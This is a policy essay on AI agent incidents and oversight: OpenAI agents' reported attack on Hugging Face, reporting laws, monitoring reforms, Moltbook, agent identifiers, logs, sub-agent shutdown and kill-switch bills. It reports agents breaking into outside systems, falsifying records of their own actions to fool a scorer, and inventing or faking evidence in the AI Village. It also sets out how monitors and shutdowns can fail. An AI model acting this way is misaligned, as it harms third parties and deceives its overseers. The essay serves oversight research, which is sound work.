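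Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but their circumstances clearly differed. Hugging Face had already published its findings and gone to the police, so OpenAI could not have kept its part quiet for long. A victim that has not noticed an incident depends entirely on the operator to disclose it.

Outsiders have accused OpenAI's agents of an earlier attack, on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that RubyGems suspended new registrations in May after bot accounts published more than 500 junk packages. The article did not connect the attack with OpenAI. On 11 September, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published the report "OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems". Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* lists both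 the report and an update published the same day by Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems.

Outsiders therefore made the connection, but the accusation does not settle who was responsible. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's chronology, which dates the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an outside platform to 26 May. RubyGems had announced the suspension by 12 May. If Kitts and his co-authors are right, OpenAI's August report missed an earlier attack on an outside service.

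### Who had a duty to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that most closely fits the case. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

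The difficulty is the definition, which has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

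Nobody was killed or injured in the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That leaves the fourth part, on deception. There is a good argument that the law applied, because the agents falsified some records of their own actions and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the falsifications were small trials aimed at a scoring program and did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

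If the law did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. This may encourage companies to report, but it also means the public would not necessarily know whether OpenAI had filed one. The emergency office is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

When a deadline runs from discovery, it also matters whose discovery counts. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its leaders understood them. If the deadline runs only from when leaders find out, a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

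The European Union's rules fit the attack better. The code of practice that OpenAI signed calls for a company to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market and took part in the attack. But OpenAI could argue that the unreleased model, which did most of the damage, fell outside rules for models on the EU market.

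The Medicare access would be harder to bring under SB 53, since entering a portal without permission need not injure anyone or deceive the developer. Data breach laws do not solve this problem, because they usually place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. Australia's scheme gives that organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach, which is little help if the organisation does not suspect one. A better rule would require an agent's operator to notify the owner of any system the agent entered without permission, within a few days and regardless of the harm.

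### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown in case nobody responds.

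The most valuable of these changes is the new default that a serious alert should stop a run unless someone can show that it is harmless. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, because on 11 July the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from their first confidential data at Hugging Face to running commands on its servers.

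OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different one. The rule also depends on how staff classify an alert, and they might not have classified the network scan of 27 June as severe.

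OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve a restart. It is building a tool that can halt tests across the company, and it has begun to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have removed or flagged them before the test without new technology.

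### Investigators, evaluators and auditors

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded both questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

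A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has, by law if necessary. The NTSB, which investigates American air crashes, can demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions, but it does not punish anyone. A similar body for AI could see trade secrets in confidence and decide for itself what to leave out of its report.

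The objection is that companies share more when they do so willingly. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while negotiating the text, they kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. That concern is reasonable for a small organisation that needs an invitation, but it is also a good argument for a legal right of access, since investigators with that right would not need to be invited back.

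Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company while it develops its models, could act before an incident. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host such evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 27 June, an evaluator who received OpenAI's security alerts might have asked why the run was continuing, but OpenAI already had employees who saw the warnings. An outsider would add most by being free to take a concern to the board or a regulator without the company's permission. However, a company that offers access voluntarily can withdraw it.

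Legislators have proposed emergency shutdown powers, but Illinois's SB 315 instead requires outside audits. An annual audit will not catch an attack that lasts a weekend, but it is better at finding gaps in monitoring. The decisive gap at OpenAI was that its monitors did not run on the tests in which it had deliberately weakened other safeguards. An auditor could have found this by comparing a list of all tests with a list of monitored ones. An audit that only confirmed that the existing monitors worked would have missed it, just as Knight Capital's review of its trading controls missed a similar gap.

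OpenAI and five other companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI's parent foundation already had a board committee on safety and security, but there is no indication that the warnings of May and June reached it before the attack. An outside auditor could help if the company gives it the unresolved alerts as well as the written policies, but the accord has no legal force, so no one can use it to compel a company that refuses.

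## Agents with many owners: identity, shared logs and shutdown

OpenAI needed ten days to stop every version of a model that ran on its own computers. Stopping agents is harder when they belong to thousands of people who have not agreed on rules. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and is the best-documented example. Agents could post, comment and vote there, while people were only supposed to read.

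### Who was posting on Moltbook

Several parties influenced each post. Matt Schlicht created and ran the site, though he said an AI assistant had written all its code. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software developed by Peter Steinberger. It sends requests to a language model chosen by the agent's owner, who also describes the agent's personality and tasks in text files. Meta bought the site in March.

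An OpenClaw agent typically wakes at intervals of four hours or more, reads the forum, decides whether to post, and goes dormant. In the forum's first days, agents seemed to found a religion, debate their own consciousness and declare humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced six of these viral phenomena to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

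The site was also badly insecure. Researchers at the security company Wiz found its database open and discovered that the 1.5 million agents the site advertised belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. The database also contained the agents' access keys, which allowed anyone who had them to post in the agents' names. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), outsiders could also edit existing posts without logging in. Every post was readable and carried an agent's name, but readers could not know whether that agent had written it or whether someone had since changed the text.

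In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle that a language model can solve much faster than a person. People could get around it by having an AI solve it for them. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that an AI was involved in sending a post, not who decided what the post should say.

Li tried to answer that question from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule posts at regular intervals, but a person can disturb the pattern by telling it to post right away. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.5. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest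 in between.

A shutdown made it possible to check this method. After the security breach, the site went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled all access keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation, since people who were directing their agents would notice the restart first. The result is reasonable support, but an attentive owner might reconnect an agent quickly without telling it what to write. Li also searched the posts for promotional language and other signs of human direction, but found no significant connection between these and timing. A person can dictate every word to an agent that posts on a timer, so the percentages are probably better evidence of who chose when to post than of who chose the content.

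*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a study of Moltbook's first three and a half days, acknowledges that its author could not verify which posts came from autonomous agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the typical agent as closer to a "programmable persona" than an independent actor, because its owner's files largely determine what it says. But owners differ in how much freedom they leave their agents, and outsiders cannot see the files.

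Moltbook's operator could limit what agents did on the site without knowing who owned them, but it could not limit what they did elsewhere. Four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, sometimes less than a second apart, and their share fell to 0.5% after the operator intervened. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that hard limits in the site's instructions changed agents' behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance.

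### Identifiers and the missing issuer

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three measures in *Visibility into AI Agents*: identifiers that show which agent is taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of agents' activity. Their 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* added ways to tie an agent to a person or company, report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Tying an agent to a person or company doesn't prevent incidents, but it gives investigators a starting point, as a number plate does after a crash.

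Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, linked to an accountable owner. The model's name is too general to identify an agent, because thousands of owners may use the same model. Even two copies with the same instructions can meet different people and do different things, and an investigator needs to know which copy sent a message.

A registry is a directory where others can look up an agent's identifier to find out who owns it. It also limits Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many. Suppose a seller owns 88 agents that all recommend it. Without a registry, a buyer's agent could mistake them for 88 satisfied customers. If a registry shows that they all belong to the seller, the buyer's agent can disregard their recommendations.

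However, someone has to issue the identifiers. A company can issue them for agents on its own platform, but people who run agents on their own computers have no equivalent issuer. Moltbook asked owners to claim their agents by posting on X. In June 2026 the site reported 206,839 human-verified agents out of nearly 2.9 million registered, or about 7%.

Reid and colleagues point out that the technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. They compare the problem with encrypted websites, which became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. The comparison is useful but slightly too hopeful, because Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who they are or whether they are honest. A similar service for agents could confirm that the same agent had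 returned, but finding a person to hold responsible would require a more expensive check, such as verifying an official document.

Withdrawing a credential is also difficult. In a decentralised system the issuer doesn't know who might rely on a credential, so it can't reliably warn them all. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for agents that run for months. Frequent renewal may still be worth the inconvenience, because the issuer can refuse each time.

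NIST, the American standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 whose subjects include agent identity. Common formats would help, since a credential is of little use if the other side's software cannot read it. But NIST is not a regulator and cannot require anyone to adopt these formats, and the people whose agents most need identifying are probably the least likely to adopt them voluntarily.

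Even a universal identifier system would leave part of Moltbook's problem unsolved. If someone steals an agent's key, the identifier points to the wrong person. Otherwise, it shows whose agent posted, but not whether the owner wrote the post, suggested the topic or had no involvement.

### What the protocols record

Two protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging messages, have become common among agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. The agent requests a list of tools from a server, calls one by name, and receives the result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card with its name, skills and address, and each task has an identifier and a status, such as working, completed or cancelled.

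These messages contain much of what an investigator needs, including a common task identifier, which the EU's AI Act does not require. But the protocols don't govern how long either side keeps the messages or whether anyone else can read them. A2A is also designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning or tools. This makes it acceptable to companies with secrets to protect, but it means an investigator can see only each agent's external behavior.

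Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents work together keep a shared log. Each organisation would record what its own agents did and sign the record with a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The signature prevents the organisation from later denying the record or changing it undetected, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

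The main benefit of shared logs is that investigators can compare different companies' records. If one company's log shows its agent sending an order for 100 laptops and another's shows its agent receiving an order for 1,000, investigators know where to look. The Consolidated Audit Trail lets American regulators compare brokers' records in a similar way. Two companies can still hide an exchange if both leave it out of their logs.

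The log should also record what an agent was allowed to do when it acted. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then notices the mistake during several days of negotiation and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A log of messages alone would show an ordinary purchase. Adding the time of each change to the limit would show that the agent had exceeded its authority and that the buyer's own software was at fault for not checking again.

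Some harms come from the combined actions of many agents, even though each agent acts reasonably and no single step is faulty. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. A complete log can show that this happened, but investigators cannot use it to identify a culprit, just as they could not use the records of the 2010 flash crash to identify one trade that caused it.

### What developers disclose

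In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) searched 63 public documents about agents for clear descriptions of each part of the software that surrounds a model. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the document clearly describes | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
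| Records of what the agent does | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop the agent before it acts | 6 |
| A check on the result that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to repair the damage after a mistake | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a developer may have a good stop function that it has not described. Still, developers and researchers explain how they watch agents far more often than how they stop them or correct what the agents did.

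The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent commercial agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Most of the agents did not tell the people and websites they dealt with that they were AI, and a website cannot apply rules for agents to visitors it cannot identify as agents.

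### Privacy and trade secrets

An agent that always uses the same identifier makes its owner easier to track. Someone might use one agent to book a clinic appointment, look for a new job and donate to a political party. The clinic, the recruiter and the party could then use the identifier to combine their records on that person. Chan and colleagues raised this concern in 2024. They also warned that large companies that already see much of agents' activity could gain more power.

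A better design would let the agent show each organisation a different identifier, while the issuer keeps a record of who owns it. A court or regulator could order the issuer to reveal the owner's name after serious harm. Existing credentials can also prove one fact without revealing others, for example that a buyer has enough money without disclosing the balance. The weakness is that a registry can detect a Sybil attack only if it can tell that two identifiers have the same owner. It could make this check privately and publish only the number of distinct owners behind a set of reviews.

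The issuer's records then become valuable to thieves. Moltbook's open database exposed private messages between agents and 35,000 email addresses, as well as the keys. The site compromised its users' privacy and still did not reliably identify who was posting. Anyone who proposes a registry of agents should have to explain why it would be safer.

Logs raise similar problems because, as Shi and DiFranzo note, a full record of an agent's work can expose sensitive data or a company's proprietary reasoning. They suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record, all with the same action identifier. Companies could go further by keeping the contents of their logs themselves and placing only a cryptographic commitment to each entry in the shared log, as a credit agency could do with its scoring model. A company could still refuse to hand over the full entry,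 so a contract or law would have to require the company to keep and produce it.

Companies have good reason to keep prompts, tools and customer data out of a shared log. They have much less reason to withhold the time of an action, the agent's identifier and the system affected, because these details reveal little about how the agent works and the system's owner has a legitimate interest in them.

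### Shutting down sub-agents

Stopping one agent may leave others running. If an agent has started sub-agents and someone stops only the first, the sub-agents can continue without supervision. Reid and colleagues list three controls:

- Recursive shutdown: an agent that receives an order to stop passes it to every sub-agent it has started, and they do the same.
- Time limits: each sub-agent stops after a set period, whether or not an order arrives.
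- Caps: the platform limits how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can call other services and how much computing power they can use.

Recursive shutdown is the most direct of these, but it depends on every agent in the chain. If the first agent crashes before it passes on the order, the order never reaches its sub-agents. An agent might also have lost its list of sub-agents. If it has asked another company's agent for help, its owner can only request that the other agent stop. A2A has a message for cancelling a task, but does not guarantee that the receiving agent will succeed.

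Time limits stop an agent without a stop message, so they are a good safeguard against abandoned sub-agents. They can also interrupt useful work, and they don't constrain an agent that has permission to extend its own limit. Caps keep a failure from growing but don't stop agents that are already running. A cap of 50 sub-agents is most reliable if the platform counts them, because an agent that starts too many may also miscount them.

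Reid and colleagues give no test results for any of the three measures, which they present as options for a company to consider. Their more general advice is to test a whole system of agents by making parts of it fail. A useful test of recursive shutdown would start a tree of sub-agents, crash one in the middle, order the first agent to stop, and count the agents still running. Companies may have done this privately, but without published results, outsiders can't know how often the order reaches the last agent.

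Moltbook accidentally tested a different control when it cancelled every access key. All the agents lost access to the site at once, and Moltbook didn't need the cooperation of any agent or owner. About three-quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous did not return during the study period, though some owners might have lost interest anyway. Cancelling the keys did not stop the agents themselves, which could continue to read email or spend money elsewhere.

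A stopped agent can also leave things behind that influence others. In mid-2025 four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude model to look for the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Shutting down o3 on the first day would not have removed the file.

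No organisation can order a halt across several platforms. Reid and colleagues observe that stock exchanges have circuit breakers and that cybersecurity teams coordinate their responses to attacks, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other people's agents in response to a false alarm.

### A network of three agents

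A small mathematical model shows how an operator can stop giving orders and still fail to stop the network. The operator gives jobs to agent 1, which passes each job to agents 2 and 3. Agent 3 does a job once. Agent 2 treats it as a standing instruction and repeats it at every step. If x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are the numbers of jobs the agents are doing and u is the number of new jobs from the operator, then:

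- x<sub>1</sub>(t+1) = u(t)
- x<sub>2</sub>(t+1) = x<sub>1</sub>(t) + x<sub>2</sub>(t)
- x<sub>3</sub>(t+1) = x<sub>1</sub>(t)

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 begin with 2, 5 and 2 jobs, and the operator sends nothing more, so u = 0.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 2 if it had begun with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

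Agents 1 and 3 stop, but agent 2 continues with seven jobs indefinitely. An operator who sees only agent 3's log reads 2, 2, 0, 0 and may conclude that everything has stopped. The log would be the same if agent 2 had begun with no jobs or a thousand.

The operator can still stop agent 2 by sending a cancelling order through agent 1. An order of −7 at step 2 reaches agent 2 two steps later and brings it to zero. But the operator has to know exactly how many jobs to cancel. An order of −5 leaves two jobs running, and one of −10 cancels three more jobs than exist. Removing agent 1 makes things worse, because it is the only path to agent 2.

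Engineers can check for both problems with tests that Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960. They write the rules of the network as a matrix A, which turns the levels at one step into the levels at the next, and the operator's point of entry as a vector B. Here B = (1, 0, 0), because orders go only to agent 1. For a network with three levels, the controllability test uses three vectors:

- B = (1, 0, 0)
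- AB = (0, 1, 1)
- A<sup>2</sup>B = (0, 1, 0)

These are the effects of a single job after one, two and three steps. The vectors are linearly independent, so the matrix they form has rank 3, the same as the number of levels. The operator can therefore bring the network to any combination of levels by choosing three orders in a row. If agent 1 is removed, orders have no effect and the rank falls to 0.

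The observability test works in the same way from the side of the log. A log of agent 3 alone corresponds to C = (0, 0, 1), and the test uses three rows:

- C = (0, 0, 1)
- CA = (1, 0, 0)
- CA<sup>2</sup> = (0, 0, 0)

The rank is only 2. The middle number, which belongs to agent 2, is zero in every row, so agent 2's level never affects the log. Adding agent 2's own log raises the rank to 3. If the agents have different owners, the operator needs the cooperation of agent 2's owner to get that log.

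The network is therefore controllable in Kalman's sense but not observable from agent 3's log. It would not meet ISO/IEC's definition of controllability, which also requires a system to show its state. That stricter definition suits the example, because an order that exists in theory is of little use to someone who can't work out its size.

The model also helps to compare the controls for sub-agents. Recursive shutdown uses the path through agent 1 and fails if that path has gone. A separate stop switch on agent 2 sets its level to zero, and the operator doesn't need to know what the level was. If a time limit made half of agent 2's jobs expire at each step, seven jobs would fall to fewer than one in three steps without a shutdown order. A cap of five would have kept the level at five. If I had to choose one control for an operator with poor logs, I would choose the time limit, because it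 needs neither a path nor a measurement.

Real agents are not linear, so these tests do not apply to them directly. In a linear network, doubling an input doubles its effect, and the rules stay the same. A language model may ignore an instruction, misread it, or respond differently when the instruction is repeated. The agents on Moltbook responded to hard limits but mostly not to advice, so the form of an instruction mattered more than its strength. Agents also start sub-agents, which adds new levels to the network while the operator is trying to measure the existing ones. Agent 3 in the example would receive seven cancellations for jobs it had already finished, and nobody can be sure how a real agent would respond.

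An operator can still draw the network and check whether a command can reach every agent and whether every agent's activity shows up in some log. A missing path is a definite problem, but even where a path exists, the operator has to test whether the command works.

### Can agents supervise one another?

People cannot read everything that large groups of agents do, so one suggestion is to have agents check each other. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point before the harm happened, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A system has k-oversight if every possible harm has at least k responsible agents.

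Their example has six factories and three lakes. The factories release one load of pollutant each, in order, and each can choose between two lakes. The fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. One agent, Pink, decides for the first three factories, and another, Purple, decides for the last three. Pink can prevent the harm alone by putting one load in each lake. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads. Purple can do the same with its own three loads. If the fish die, each agent could have saved them, so the system has two-oversight.

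Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of the decisions among agents gives k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. For a designer, this means that adding supervisors does not always add safety, since two agents with the right powers can provide as much of this kind of protection as ten.

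The proof concerns only what agents are able to do. Pink and Purple could both have saved the fish, but the fish can still die if both choose badly. Two-oversight protects against one faulty agent only if the other recognises the danger and acts on it. Language models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also cite experiments in which one persuasive hostile agent reduced the accuracy of a group's debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack instead of preventing it.

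The theorem also assumes that each agent knows what stage the process has reached when it decides. In the three-agent network, a supervisor that saw only agent 3's log would not know whether it had anything to prevent. Peer oversight therefore depends on shared logs and cannot replace them.

Someone must also have the authority to divide up the decisions. A company can do this for its own agents, and it could reasonably let one agent veto payments proposed by another that uses a different model. On a forum like Moltbook, where the agents belong to 17,000 people, nobody can assign such powers. The site can block an action in its own software, and each owner can switch off their own agents, but neither can appoint a supervisor that everyone's agents have to obey.

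## Laws for an emergency shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act and its alternatives

Moltbook could cancel every agent's access to its site, and OpenAI could shut down models on its own computers, but both companies decided for themselves when to do so. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed that the federal government should be able to order such a stop. California's governor has since proposed a state version. Under the federal bill, companies would have to build and operate the means of stopping their own systems, and officials would have no direct access to their servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

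### Who must be able to stop what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers this technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

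The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the thresholds could change. The department may need to clarify the last threshold. If "technology" means a particular model, the law might not cover a model launched in March 2027 until 2028, because that model would have earned nothing in 2026.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (the computation by which a model answers a request or chooses an agent's next action), cut off users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also mentions throttling, or slowing a system down. But under the bill, the department only has to consider requiring throttling and other mild measures, such as disabling one capability or moving customers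 to an earlier version. It is odd that the bill leaves these measures optional, since they would probably limit disruption the most.

The bill also does not explicitly require testing the switch. The department would publish standards for shutdown within 180 days, but companies would not have to follow them. The department would not have to check that a stop had worked unless it had ordered one. A company that discovered a technical defect in its switch could take 30 days to repair it without violating the law.

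### What would count as an emergency

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
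- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last kind is very broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system gaining access to its own weights, but they do not limit the definition. An agent that obeys a forged email has arguably pursued an unintended goal, even if the mistake costs only $50. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, so they could either send the department many trivial reports or decide for themselves which incidents to leave out.

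The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could still claim the exemption under that phrase. A better exemption would end as soon as a system under test reached an outside network.

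### Orders and appeals

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm to the department that it had complied. Inspectors would then verify its compliance.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no standard of proof for the secretary's decision and no expiry date for an order. A company might therefore have to keep a model offline for months while the court considered the case, unless the court suspended the order.

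Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. Companies would find penalties of that size much harder to treat as a business expense than the ones Knight Capital and Cruise paid.

### Rival bills and California's plan

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when he joins the Democratic leadership in the House.

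Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch. The companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy thought this would only cause delay. An objection to unanimous consent blocks only the fast route, so senators can still take up the bill through the ordinary process, although the New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that Paul had killed it.

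WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other federal proposals. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST for ways to discover and control agents, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development. The FRONTIER Act could therefore stop work on a model before its release, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

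In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself impose a kill switch. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026), the order asked them to consider having an independent organisation continually verify that each switch works. It also asked them to consider requiring companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which would close the gap in SB 53.

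The resulting report proposed letting state officials order an immediate stop, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

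| Proposal | Who could order a stop | On what grounds | Status on 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | The company's own judgment | Blocked on the Senate's fast route |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House |
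| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control | Draft legislation, not yet law |

California's plan is better designed than the federal bill because it calls for proof that the switch works, a standard of evidence and an end to each order. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce new bills only from 7 December, which leaves them about two weeks to meet his deadline.

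Congress could also override part of the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reports. California would need those audits and reports to know when to use its shutdown power. In a summary released on 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors described a version that would let states keep stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no revised bill text has followed.

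### Where an AI system can be stopped

Shutting down an AI system can mean ending one program or cutting the power to a building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the levels at which someone can intervene. A different organisation may have technical control at each level, and it need not be the AI's developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad measures. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them.

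The speeds in this table are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared for a stop and knows what it is looking for.

| Where | What a stop does | Speed | What else it may halt | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent's owner ends the program | Seconds | Unfinished work | Sub-agents running elsewhere and instructions already sent |
| Credentials and network links | The owner or an outside service cancels the agent's keys or blocks its connections | Seconds to minutes, but some keys work until they expire | Other programs that share the keys or connections | Agents with different keys or another connection |
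| The developer's model service | The developer refuses requests from one account, or for the whole model | Seconds for an account, perhaps days for every version of a model | One customer's other tools, or every customer's | Copies of the model on other companies' computers |
| The data centre | Its operator shuts down servers or cuts the power | Minutes | Unrelated customers' services | Copies in other data centres, which may take over automatically |
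| The chips | The data centre's operator disconnects particular chips | Seconds to minutes | Other jobs on the same chips | Jobs that have moved to other chips |

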